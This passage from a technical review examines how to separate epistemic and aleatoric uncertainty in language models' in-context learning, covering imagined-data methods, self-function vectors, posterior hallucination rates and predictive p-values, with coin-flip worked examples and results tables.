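In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues filled long prompts by repeating the same four or ten examples. Repetition did not reduce the average entropy the way different examples did, which suggests that the model benefits from the information in a long prompt rather than its length.

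### Adding an imagined answer

Jayasekera and colleagues keep the real examples and add an imagined one. Let $x$ be the real question and $y$ its unknown answer, and let $z$ be an imagined question with answer $u$. They compute the entropy that would remain, on average, after seeing $u$:

$$V_a(z)=\mathbb{E}_{u\mid z,D}\big[H[p(y\mid x,u,z,D)]\big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big].$$

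The right-hand side is the aleatoric uncertainty, so $V_a(z)$ is an upper bound on it. Subtracting the bound from the total entropy gives a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty. Both bounds also hold when variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

For the coin after seven heads in ten flips, the forecasts of 9/13 after an imagined head and 8/13 after an imagined tail have variances of 0.2130 and 0.2367. The average is

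$$\tfrac23\times 0.2130+\tfrac13\times 0.2367=0.2209,$$

which is indeed above the true aleatoric variance of 0.2051.

The proof uses two facts. First, extra information never increases entropy on average, so the entropy of $y$ given both θ and $u$ is no greater than its entropy given $u$ alone. Second, the examples are independent given θ, so once θ is known, $u$ adds no information about $y$. The entropy given both is therefore the entropy given θ, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the bound and the aleatoric uncertainty is the epistemic uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the imagined answer.

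That gap can be large. The total variance of the coin is 0.2222, so the lower bound on the epistemic variance is 0.0013, only 1/13 of the true 0.0171. The epistemic variance is also 1/13 of the total variance. If the imagined question repeats the real one, these two fractions are equal for any binary outcome, and also for the normal regression models that Jayasekera and colleagues analyse. After a hundred flips, the bound would be only 1/103 of the epistemic variance. A single imagined answer gives a close bound only if most of the uncertainty is epistemic, as with the coin that has the same face on both sides.

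More imagined answers would tighten the bound. For the coin, $m$ flips recover a fraction $m/(m+12)$ of the epistemic variance, as in short runs of predictive resampling. In linear regression, a few imagined inputs with extreme values could determine the coefficients almost exactly. Jayasekera and colleagues use only one imagined question at a time to keep the search manageable. They try several candidates and keep the one with the lowest $V_a(z)$. With 20 candidates and two possible answers, this takes 61 forecasts for each ordering of the examples.

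### Shuffling and filtering

The proof assumes an exchangeable model, and the researchers try to approximate one in two ways. They average every forecast over several random orderings of the prompt. They also check that imagining a question, without being told its answer, leaves the forecast for the real question nearly unchanged. For each candidate, they average the new forecasts over the possible imagined answers and require

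$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x,z,D)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,D)\big)<\epsilon.$$

The martingale property makes this divergence zero for the coin. In a test on simulated data, shuffling the examples lowered it for language models.

The researchers rank the candidates by their KL divergence and set the threshold ε at a chosen rank instead of fixing its value in advance. The filter therefore always keeps the most consistent candidates, even if none is very consistent.

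A model that copies the imagined answer when a question is repeated would also pass this check, but all of its uncertainty would count as epistemic, as it does for the lists that repeat their first answer forever. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but not sufficient.

In their tests, repeating the question gave both Qwen2.5 models their lowest aleatoric estimates, but also relatively large KL divergences. The researchers preferred small changes to a numerical input, or a rephrased version of a text question. The lowest of several noisy estimates may still fall below the true aleatoric uncertainty, in which case it is no longer an upper bound.

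### What the imagined answers can do

With 15 simulated examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B's estimated epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the examples and rose with distance from them. Adding examples reduced it. The aleatoric estimate peaked near the class boundary in classification, and in regression it correctly distinguished high-noise regions from low-noise regions. Jayasekera and colleagues describe this evaluation as qualitative, so it is stronger evidence for where the estimates rise and fall than for their size.

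They also used the estimates to play a bandit game with five buttons. One button pays out with a probability 0.2 higher than the other four. The player always presses the button with the highest

$$Q+\alpha U,$$

where $Q$ is the model's estimate of the average payoff, $U$ is its uncertainty, and α controls how much the player explores. $U$ can be either the total variance or the epistemic variance alone.

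Using total variance can make a player keep pressing a worse button even after learning every payoff rate exactly. If the best button pays 80% of the time and the others 60%, the variances are 0.16 and 0.24. With α = 5, the best button scores 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.6, while each of the others scores 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.8.

The table gives the average loss per round compared with always pressing the best button. The last column is the share of runs in which a player using total variance never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. This happened in no runs with epistemic variance.

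| Average of best and other payoffs | α | Loss, total variance | Loss, epistemic variance | Best button abandoned, total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.124 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 | 70% |

Epistemic variance gave a lower average loss in four of the six settings, although results varied a lot between runs. The clearer benefit is that the player kept trying the best button. However, UCB1, a standard algorithm that bases its exploration bonus on how often it has pressed each button, also never abandoned the best button. Its average loss was 0.094 in all three games. To explore well, a player needs an uncertainty measure that shrinks as observations accumulate, but the measure doesn't have to estimate epistemic variance accurately.

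The results were weaker when Jayasekera and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar questions. They put 15 examples from one yes-or-no question set in the prompt and mixed test questions from that set with questions from another. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher for the unfamiliar questions. Epistemic uncertainty had a higher AUROC than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but the averages were almost the same, 0.584 and 0.575. In three pairings, its AUROC was below 0.5, so the unfamiliar questions tended to get lower epistemic uncertainty than the familiar ones. The researchers note that the question sets may not be different enough to test this well.

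### Reading the task from inside the network

In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) look for the latent concept in the network's internal activity. They build on work by Eric Todd and colleagues on function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of certain attention heads (units that work in parallel within each attention layer) over many prompts for the same task. Adding a function vector to the network's internal state can make the network perform the task without any examples.

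A self-function vector comes from a single prompt instead, so it can reflect what the model has made of those particular examples. The method has four steps:

1. Scramble the labels in some prompts. Replace one attention head's output with its average from correctly labelled prompts, and measure the effect on the probability of the right answer. Keep the 20 heads with the largest effects.
2. Add up the outputs of those heads at the last token of the prompt of interest. This sum is the self-function vector.
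3. Add the vector to the network's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, and read off the new forecast.
4. Take the entropy of the new forecast as the aleatoric uncertainty. Subtract it from the entropy of the original forecast to get the epistemic uncertainty.

In principle, the aleatoric uncertainty is an average over $N$ vectors $v_i$ that represent different plausible values of θ:

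$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H[p(y\mid x,D,v_i)].$$

In practice, Chung and colleagues set $N=1$. For the coin, this would replace the whole posterior with one value of θ. If that value is 2/3, the entropy is 0.918 bits, equal to the total, so the epistemic uncertainty would be zero. If it is 1/2, the entropy is 1 bit, more than the total, so the epistemic uncertainty would be negative. One vector can give the right answer only if it has the same effect as averaging over the posterior.

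To justify using a single vector, the researchers compared it with averages over up to 50 vectors, each built from a random selection of heads. The typical difference was about 0.024, compared with an average aleatoric estimate of 1.302. But varying the heads is not the same as sampling values of θ. Also, the epistemic part is what remains after subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so an error that is small relative to the aleatoric part can be large relative to the epistemic part.

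### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

Chung and colleagues argue that good performance on tasks such as error detection doesn't show that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty, so they change the prompt in ways meant to affect only one kind. Flipping some of the example labels should raise aleatoric uncertainty. The table shows the rank correlation between the share of flipped labels and each estimate for Llama 2 70B.

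| Task | Self-function vector | Total entropy | Method of Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.566 | 0.491 | 0.430 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.476 | 0.389 | 0.305 |
| News topics | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Emotions | 0.416 | 0.387 | 0.367 |

The new method did best on four of the five tasks. With the 7B model, it was close to total entropy on most tasks but worse on GSM8K. The last column is hard to interpret because Chung and colleagues use the usual names but don't specify which of Ling and colleagues' two parts it contains.

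A higher correlation is not always better here either. The researchers flipped 0, 30, 60, 90 or 100% of the labels. Suppose there are four options and each flipped label becomes one of the three wrong ones at random. For someone who knows the right answers, the label entropy is 0, 1.36, 1.92, 1.90 and 1.58 bits. It falls at the end because labels that are always wrong rule out one option. A perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.6 with the share of flipped labels.

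To change epistemic uncertainty, the researchers reworded the questions and inserted stray symbols. These changes should not affect an aleatoric estimate, so its correlation with their severity should be near zero. For Llama 2 70B, the correlation was 0.026 for the estimate from self-function vectors and 0.081 for total entropy. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two correlations were nearly the same, at 0.289 and 0.295, and Ling and colleagues' method had a lower one, 0.110.

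It is unclear whether garbled questions raise only epistemic uncertainty. Chung and colleagues chose their manipulations by applying Jayasekera and colleagues' method to simulated data, so the new test shares that method's weaknesses. Their main text says that unfamiliar questions raised epistemic uncertainty in large models while aleatoric uncertainty stayed mostly fixed, but their appendix says the reverse.

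### If there is no latent parameter

All three methods produce numbers for any language model, Bayesian or not. Without a latent parameter, Ling and colleagues' formula still measures how much forecasts differ between sets of examples, and the result is never negative. But the result no longer measures information about a concept that the examples share.

Jayasekera and colleagues' upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty loses its meaning if the model isn't Bayesian, because there is then no true aleatoric uncertainty for it to exceed. Suppose a model's forecast of heads is 2/3, but drops to 1/2 after any imagined flip. The average entropy rises from 0.918 bits to 1 bit, which is impossible for a Bayesian model. They cap the aleatoric estimate at the total, so they would report no epistemic uncertainty. If the forecast instead rose to 0.9 after any imagined flip, the average entropy would fall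 to 0.469 bits, and they would count the other 0.449 bits as epistemic. Their filter should flag the change in the average forecast, a KL divergence of 0.22 bits, but only if other candidates have smaller divergences.

Adding a self-function vector likewise changes the forecast whether or not the vector represents a concept. The procedure does not guarantee that the entropy will fall, whereas a Bayesian's entropy must fall on average when the Bayesian learns θ.

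The estimates can still be useful without a latent parameter. Models make mistakes on both ambiguous and unfamiliar questions, so a score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty may detect errors better than scores that separate them. Chung and colleagues' method did fairly well at detecting wrong answers. With Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.749 on GSM8K, compared with 0.554 for total entropy, but the gain was at most 0.03 on the other four tasks. They used validation data to choose the best of 63 combinations of layer and number of heads for this test.

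AUROC and rank correlation also depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't be used to check whether the scores are the right size. For the coin after ten flips, the epistemic variance estimated from one imagined answer is 13 times too small. If every estimate were too small by that same factor, the AUROC wouldn't change, and a bandit player could compensate by multiplying α by 13.

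## Can imagined data predict when a model will answer wrongly?

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, propose the posterior hallucination rate, which estimates the share of answers that will be wrong. Anyone with labelled questions can check it by counting mistakes. A score that only ranks questions by uncertainty doesn't provide such an estimate. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, ask whether the model suits the task. Both methods use predictive resampling, in which the model writes extra examples and conditions on them, and neither needs the right answer to the user's question.

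### Answers that don't fit the task

In the first paper's opening example, a prompt contains news snippets labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, followed by an unlabelled snippet about British canoeists. Llama 2 7B gave six wrong answers out of 24, and three of those were "Olympics", which describes the snippet well enough but isn't one of the labels. Jesson and colleagues judge an answer by the task that the examples imply, so they count "Olympics" as a hallucination even though it isn't a false statement about the world.

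For a task θ and a question $x$, they define a likely set $A(\theta,x)$, which contains the most probable answers and has a total probability of at least 1 − ε. A hallucination is any answer outside this set. If the true task were known, the true hallucination rate would be the share of the model's answers that fall outside its likely set. Since it isn't known, they average over the posterior:

$$h_\varepsilon(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\Big[P\big(y\notin A(\theta,x)\big)\Big],\qquad y\sim p(y\mid x,D).$$

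The answer $y$ comes from the model's ordinary forecast, independently of the θ that judges it.

The choice of ε changes what the rate measures. For a coin, the less likely side is a hallucination if its probability is below ε. The table applies this to three coins, each with a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The last column shows the chance that a guess drawn from the forecast differs from the real flip.

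| Coin | Rate, ε = 0.05 | Rate, ε = 0.75 | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bias of 2/3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| Seven heads in ten | 0.0005 | 0.371 | 0.444 |
| Same face twice | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

With a low ε, tails is a valid outcome for the first coin, so the hallucination rate is zero. With a high ε, every tail counts as a hallucination even though the coin is known, so the rate includes aleatoric uncertainty. The rate equals the share of wrong guesses only for the third coin, where knowing the coin determines the outcome. A classification task with one right answer per question is like the third coin if knowing the task is enough to know the answer.

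### The algorithm

A language model doesn't provide θ, so the algorithm uses a long imagined dataset in its place:

1. Start from the $n$ real examples. Have the model write a new question and its answer, add the pair to the prompt, and continue until the prompt contains $N$ pairs.
2. Ask the real question $K$ times with this extended prompt, and record the log probability of each answer. The ε-quantile of these values is the cutoff for the likely set.
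3. Ask the real question $K$ times with the original prompt.
4. Compute the log probability of each answer from step 3 under the extended prompt. Count the answer as a hallucination if the value is below the cutoff.
5. Repeat all of this $M$ times with new imagined pairs, and average the share of hallucinations.

If the examples leave the task unclear, the model will generate imagined pairs for different tasks in different runs, and many answers to the original prompt will look improbable under those tasks. The imagined pairs will agree with the answers if the examples settle the task. Doob's theorem justifies using imagined data in place of θ, because an endless imagined dataset determines θ for a Bayesian model.

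The method needs two assumptions. The first is that the data have a de Finetti representation, meaning that the examples are independent draws given some latent task θ. Jesson and colleagues argue in a footnote that this is mild for text, because θ can be the list of probabilities of all possible question-answer pairs. The second is that the language model's forecasts approximate the posterior predictive for these data. The definition of in-context learning doesn't guarantee this, and Jesson and colleagues say it "must be assumed".

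The computation is heavy. In their language experiments, assessing one question takes 50 imagined pairs and 1,000 sampled answers.

### A test with known answers

To compare the estimate with the true rate, the researchers trained a transformer modelled on Llama 2 on 8,000 random curves, each with 2,000 noisy points. They then tested it on 200 new curves of the same kind, with ε = 0.05, 100 imagined pairs and 40 repetitions. With two examples in the prompt, both the estimated and true rates dipped at those examples' inputs. Both rates fell as the prompt grew. The estimate was close to the true rate for short prompts but increasingly below it for longer ones.

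Jesson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the posterior rate differs from the true rate. First, the network's forecasts differ from the exact posterior predictive, perhaps partly because a transformer isn't perfectly exchangeable. Second, the posterior rate is an average over possible curves, while the true rate concerns one particular curve, so the two rates would differ even if the forecasts were perfect.

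The second cause can explain scatter but not a consistent shortfall. If the forecasts are exact and the test curves come from the prior, the posterior gives the correct frequency of each possible curve, so the true rate averages out to the posterior rate over many curves.

Errors in the forecasts could explain why the shortfall grows. Suppose that, after many examples, the network's forecast settles one noise standard deviation away from the true curve. About 17% of its answers then fall outside the true 95% interval. But the imagined points come from the same faulty forecast, so the estimated share stays near 5%. With few examples, uncertainty about the curve is large enough to hide such an error.

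Stopping the imagined data early also lowers the estimate. The next table shows the effect for an exact Bayesian with a flat prior estimating the mean of normal data with known noise, again with ε = 0.05.

| Real examples | Exact rate | 100 imagined | 5 imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.166 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| 32 | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

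The rate can't fall below 0.05, because even if the mean were known, 5% of answers would fall outside the interval. With five imagined examples, most of the signal disappears, but with 100 the error is small, which fits the researchers' observation that changing the number of examples didn't remove the shortfall.

In a further experiment, the researchers used straight lines and cubic curves, for which they could calculate the posterior hallucination rate almost exactly. The network's estimates were close to the calculated rate, and they take this as support for their second explanation. But the prompts in this experiment had only one, two or eight examples, while the shortfall in the main test was worst for long prompts.

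### Six language tasks

Nobody knows the true likely set for real text, so Jesson and colleagues compared their estimate with the error rate, the share of sampled answers that differ from the correct label. They set ε to 0.75, which in practice makes only the most probable label acceptable. They used prompts with 2 to 32 examples, but only five imagined pairs and ten repetitions. The models, Llama 2 7B from 2023 and Gemma 2 9B from 2024, are now several generations old.

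| Task | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | Follows error rate | Follows |
| Subjective or objective sentence | Follows | Follows |
| News topic | Follows | Follows |
| Do two medical questions match? | Diverges, model near chance | Follows, model near chance |
| Does one sentence imply another? | Diverges, model near chance | Follows |
| What does a pronoun refer to? | Diverges, model near chance | Diverges, model near chance |

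They explain the failures by saying that Llama can't do the last three tasks, so its forecasts don't approximate the posterior predictive and the second assumption fails. The estimate covers only hallucinations caused by too few examples.

They illustrate the distinction with the integral of $x^2$ from −3 to 3, which is 18. A model that can integrate may still be uncertain whether to answer "18", "eighteen" or a fraction. They call this uncertainty "special epistemic", and more examples would resolve it by showing which form the user wants. A model that never learned calculus might answer 17 or "Wednesday", and more examples of integrals may not help. They call this uncertainty "general epistemic". The posterior hallucination rate is meant to measure only special epistemic uncertainty.

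Poor ability doesn't always make the estimate wrong, though, as Gemma's result on medical questions shows. The estimate also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose half the correct labels are "similar" and half are "different". A model that gives each label a probability of about 1/2 will be wrong half the time, and its estimated error rate will also be about 1/2. A model that always gives "different" a probability of 0.9 will be wrong just as often, but its estimated rate will be only 0.1 if the imagined pairs don't change that probability. The researchers found Gemma's result surprising, but it would make sense if Gemma gave the possible answers to those questions similar probabilities.

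The same calculation raises doubts about how much the imagined data contribute. In a task with two labels and ε = 0.75, if five imagined pairs never change which label is more probable, the estimated rate is the probability of the less likely label, which the model's original forecast already gives. The estimate could therefore follow the error rate on the easier tasks because the original forecasts are fairly well calibrated. Jesson and colleagues compare their estimate with the mutual information, which they also compute from imagined data, but a comparison with the original forecast would be more informative.

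They varied the settings on the film reviews. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in each benchmark that a straight-line fit to the estimate explains. One benchmark, the model hallucination rate, uses real labelled examples instead of the imagined pairs.

| Imagined pairs | Repetitions | Answers per prompt | Error rate | Model hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.702 | 0.618 |
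| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.705 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.764 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.719 | 0.689 |

More sampling helped. Doubling the number of imagined pairs made almost no difference with the original amount of sampling. With more sampling, doubling the pairs improved the fit to the model hallucination rate but worsened the fit to the error rate.

The model hallucination rate is easier to estimate, because it still uses the same language model's probabilities to determine which answers are likely. With ε = 0.05, the estimate followed this rate on all six tasks for both Llama and Gemma. But if a model always gives each of two labels a probability of at least 5%, the estimate and the model hallucination rate are both zero, so they agree no matter how many answers are wrong.

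### Checking whether the model suits the task

The second paper covers the failures that the first one leaves out. It adapts posterior predictive checks, a standard test of whether a Bayesian model fits. Statisticians simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look unusual beside them.

For example, suppose the coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, then only once in the next ten. If the forecast for heads is 2/3 on each of those next ten flips, their total log loss is 14.8 bits. We then draw a bias from the posterior, simulate ten flips with it, compute their log loss in the same way, and repeat many times. Only about 0.6% of the simulated sets have a loss at least that high. This share, 0.006, is the posterior predictive p-value. A low value suggests that the model doesn't fit, perhaps because someone swapped the coin.

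The measure of misfit, called the discrepancy, can use either the overall forecast or the forecast given θ. In an example adapted from Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, two models both forecast that the next value will follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first model, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but the mean is very uncertain. In the second, the mean is almost certain, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The actual value is 0.5.

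| Discrepancy | p-value, unsure of the mean | p-value, expects noise |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the overall forecast | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Log loss given θ | 0.006 | 0.62 |

Unlike the overall forecast, the second discrepancy can distinguish the two models, because most of the means that are plausible under the first model make 0.5 nearly impossible. A low p-value of this kind can therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that it needs more examples.

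To compute the log loss given θ for a language model, the generative predictive p-value again substitutes imagined data:

1. Extend the prompt with imagined pairs.
2. Generate a new dataset from the extended prompt, drawing each example independently.
3. Compute the average log loss per token of this dataset and of some held-out real examples, both under the extended prompt.
4. Repeat, and report how often the generated data have at least as high a loss as the held-out data.

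If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the method predicts that the model can't do the task. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei prove that, with infinitely many imagined pairs and a suitable Bayesian model, this p-value equals the ordinary posterior predictive p-value. They leave the error from stopping at a finite number of pairs to future work.

This method needs labeled held-out examples, which the posterior hallucination rate does not. Someone who has those examples could also ask the model the questions and count its mistakes. With 64 questions, the standard error of a 50% error rate is about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish guessing from 90% accuracy. With four questions, it is 25 points, so a sensitive check that used more than the labels could be valuable.

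### Which tasks the p-value separates

For Llama 2 7B, the researchers chose two tasks that it does well, film-review sentiment and news topics, and two on which it barely beats guessing, medical question pairs and sentence implication. They used 4 to 64 examples, ten imagined pairs and 20 repetitions. The p-values were clearly higher for the first two tasks. A simpler version of the method, which skips the imagined pairs and uses the overall forecast, also separated the tasks. It raised fewer false alarms, while the full version caught more of the tasks that Llama couldn't do. With a threshold of 0.05, the full version was generally the more accurate. (With 20 repetitions the p-value moves in steps of 0.05, so this threshold flags a task only if none of the generated datasets has a loss as high as the held-out data.)

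In a separate experiment, small transformers trained on one kind of curve or image could usually detect another kind. For the curves, the full version, unlike the simpler one, also gave lower p-values when the prompt had too few examples for accurate predictions.

Adding imagined pairs made the method worse on Gemma 2 9B, a newer model. The simpler version, which leaves them out, separated film reviews from medical question pairs, but the full method did not. It often flagged film reviews as beyond the model's ability, even though Gemma handles them well. One possible reason is that a model can predict its own text more easily than human writing, so real held-out examples look unusual after a prompt full of generated ones.

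It is also unclear whether the p-value reflects a model's inability to do the task or just its unfamiliarity with the text. The log loss covers every token of an example, including the question, while the label may be only one token in thirty. A model could predict the text of medical questions well and still be unable to tell whether two of them match, or the reverse. With only four datasets for Llama and two for Gemma, the difference in p-values might come from the style of the text. Computing the loss on the labels alone would help separate these explanations.

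### Later criticism

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that researchers should reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and treat expressed uncertainty separately. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly under some rewording of the question, and a "confabulation" if no rewording or sampling setting that they try produces the right answer. They tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. The detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error.

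This criticism applies directly to the posterior hallucination rate, which is high when a model's answers conflict with its own imagined examples. The model that gives "different" a probability of 0.9 for every question is an extreme case of confident error, yet its estimated rate is low. Kim, Gal and colleagues find that signals from inside the network are more informative about confabulations than anything in the output. They also report that about ten rewordings of a question are enough to classify an error fairly reliably, though this requires knowing the correct answer.

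Chung and colleagues object to methods that manipulate the prompt, because small changes can affect in-context learning greatly and unpredictably. Adding imagined examples is such a change. Kim and colleagues also found that the drift in repeated answers was concentrated in roughly the first five, and the language tests of the posterior hallucination rate used five imagined pairs. Repeated answers to one question aren't new examples, so the drift may not carry over. If it does, very short runs could combine the least stable forecasts with the largest truncation error.

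### Can a false assumption still give useful estimates?

Jesson and colleagues knew that language models had failed the martingale tests of Falck and colleagues. They call those tests "stringent" and argue that a Bayesian view can have practical benefits even if in-context learning isn't exactly Bayesian. This is right in general, since people get good answers from the normal distribution even though it is a false description of most data. An estimated error rate only has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand, such as whether to send a question to a human expert.

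The evidence for this estimate is narrower. It follows the error rate on tasks the models can do, so the approach can be useful in practice. But if that usefulness came from the Bayesian reasoning, imagined data should improve on the original forecast, and longer runs should generally improve on shorter ones. The first comparison is missing. On the second, the results for film reviews are mixed, and the version without any imagined data worked better for Gemma's p-values.

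A user also can't tell from the posterior hallucination rate alone whether it is reliable for a new task. Llama's estimates diverged from the error rate on three tasks, and finding this out required labelled answers. The simpler p-value could serve as a first filter, with the user estimating the rate only for tasks that pass. On Gemma's medical questions, however, this filter would discard a good estimate. The p-value correctly flags a task that the model can't do, but the estimated hallucination rate is still accurate.

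## How far can an estimate be trusted when the model is only approximately Bayesian?

Other estimates that depend on Bayesian behaviour can fail without warning, as the posterior hallucination rate can on tasks where a model is near chance. They can fail for several reasons, each of which needs its own check.

| Source of error | How it shows | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent forecasts | Forecasts drift along imagined runs or change when the examples are reordered | Martingale tests; several orderings of the same prompt |
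| Wrong prior or likelihood | Stated probabilities and intervals miss real outcomes | Calibration and coverage on real labelled cases |
| Too few imagined steps | The spread keeps changing as runs get longer | A plot of the spread against run length |
| Examples not exchangeable with the new case | Errors are larger on recent cases, or chosen examples differ from random ones | Forecasts of recent cases from older ones; prompts with random examples |

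With more seed answers, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent but less well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, so a model can improve on one check while getting worse on another.

### A coherent forecaster with the wrong prior

Suppose a forecaster predicts flips of coins whose biases are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but its prior is Beta(100,100), which strongly favours fair coins. After $h$ heads in ten flips, the forecaster assigns a probability of $(100+h)/210$ to heads on the next flip. These forecasts are exactly exchangeable, so they pass any test of whether they are consistent with one another.

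| Heads in ten flips | Forecast of heads | How often heads comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.917 |

The forecaster's 95% interval for the bias is about 0.135 wide and always lies close to 1/2. It contains the true bias for only about 14% of the coins. Predictive resampling would reproduce this interval, and longer runs would only reproduce it more exactly.

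We can quickly detect the problem by comparing the forecasts with real outcomes. If we group the forecasts below 1/2 separately from the rest, the expected calibration error is 0.21. But if we put them all in one group, the average forecast and the frequency of heads are both 1/2, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

Simeone and Romano likewise point out that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty meaningfully only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. More examples eventually correct a bad prior, though sometimes slowly. After 900 heads in 1,000 flips, this forecaster still gives heads a probability of only 0.83.

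### Examples that are not a random sample

Many systems fill the prompt with the labelled examples most similar to the new case. Suppose half the reviews in a library are negative, but the new review is a complaint about cold soup, and nine of the ten reviews most similar to it are negative. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability that the new review is negative is 10/12, or 0.83, which may be sensible. But if we use the same ten reviews to estimate the share of negative reviews in the whole library, the posterior has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true share of 0.5 is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

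The martingale tests can't detect this error because it comes from how the system chose the examples. Repeating the estimate with randomly chosen examples would reveal it. Near-duplicates cause a related problem, since ten copies of one complaint contain little more evidence than one.

Data can also drift over time, for instance when a restaurant hires a new chef. To check for drift, we can forecast recent cases from older ones and compare the errors with those on cases held out at random. If the data are stable, the errors should be about the same.

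### What a small log loss guarantees

Incoherent forecasts would matter less if a low log loss limited the damage. Pinsker's inequality provides such a limit. If the KL divergence between two distributions is $D$ bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,D}.$$

After 256 coin flips, Chlon and colleagues found an excess log loss of 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B. The model's probability of heads can therefore differ from the Bayesian one by at most 0.083 on average. They measured an average difference of about 0.04.

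Predictive resampling depends on whole runs, and excess log loss adds up along a run. At 0.020 bits per flip, the excess over 100 imagined flips is 2 bits, which raises the limit on the difference in probabilities to 0.83. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this limit guarantees almost nothing, and by 145 flips it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

This is a missing guarantee, not a measured error of 0.83, because two forecasters can have the same log loss when only one of them gets the frequency wrong. For a coin known to be fair, a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.583 has an excess loss of 0.020 bits per flip, and so does one who alternates between 0.583 and 0.417. In 100 imagined flips, the first produces about 58 heads on average, while the second produces the correct 50.

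Epistemic uncertainty can be wrong by much more. The next table compares three forecasters after 256 flips of a fair coin. The forgetful one gives each new flip 6% of the total weight, which makes it less forgetful than any of the models Gupta and colleagues fitted, all of which gave the latest flip at least 9%.

| Forecaster | Excess log loss on the next flip (bits) | Variance in endless imagined runs |
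|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0 | 0.001 |
| Bayesian forecast, never updated on imagined flips | 0 | 0 |
| Forgetful | 0.020 | 0.24 |

All three have the martingale property. The forgetful forecaster's excess matches Qwen's, yet predictive resampling would make its epistemic variance about 250 times too large. Even after 100 imagined flips, the variance of its forecast would be about 0.07. Nobody has shown that Qwen behaves like this, but its low log loss on the next flip doesn't rule it out.

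A better test scores forecasts for several observations together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applied this test to image classifiers. A small addition to an existing network gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with less than twice the parameters of a single network.

### When imagined data vary too little

Even a forecaster with the martingale property and very long runs can give intervals of the wrong width. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) explain in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* that, for correct coverage, the variance across imagined runs should match the variance the estimate would have if someone collected the real data again.

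Call the first variance $V_{\text{imagined}}$ and the second $V_{\text{real}}$. In large samples, an interval with a nominal coverage of 95% actually covers the value that the forecaster converges to with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{imagined}}}{V_{\text{real}}}}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the variances are equal, the result is 95%.

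In the simplest example, the forecaster estimates the mean correctly but generates values with only half the variance of the real data. The formula gives 83% coverage. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, coverage was between 77% and 86%.

Something similar could happen with a language model. In tests by Falck and colleagues, GPT-3.5 generated values with a variance of 0.711 when the prompt gave the variance as 1. If everything else were right, this would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval for the mean to about 90%.

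The remedy is to start the imagined runs from different versions of the data:

1. Draw $n$ observations at random from the $n$ real ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Generate several imagined runs from this resampled dataset.
3. Repeat with new resampled datasets, and pool the results of all the runs.

This is called bagging. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues replaced 1,000 runs from the original data with 20 runs from each of 50 resampled datasets. The variance of the pooled results is approximately $V_{\text{real}}+V_{\text{imagined}}$, which is never less than $V_{\text{real}}$. In the example with too little variance, coverage rose to between 97% and 99.5%.

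However, if the original forecaster was right, bagging doubles the variance in large samples. A nominal 95% interval is then about 41% wider than necessary and covers the true value 99.4% of the time. For the coin after seven heads in ten flips, bagging the uniform-prior forecaster raises the variance from 0.0171 to 0.0306.

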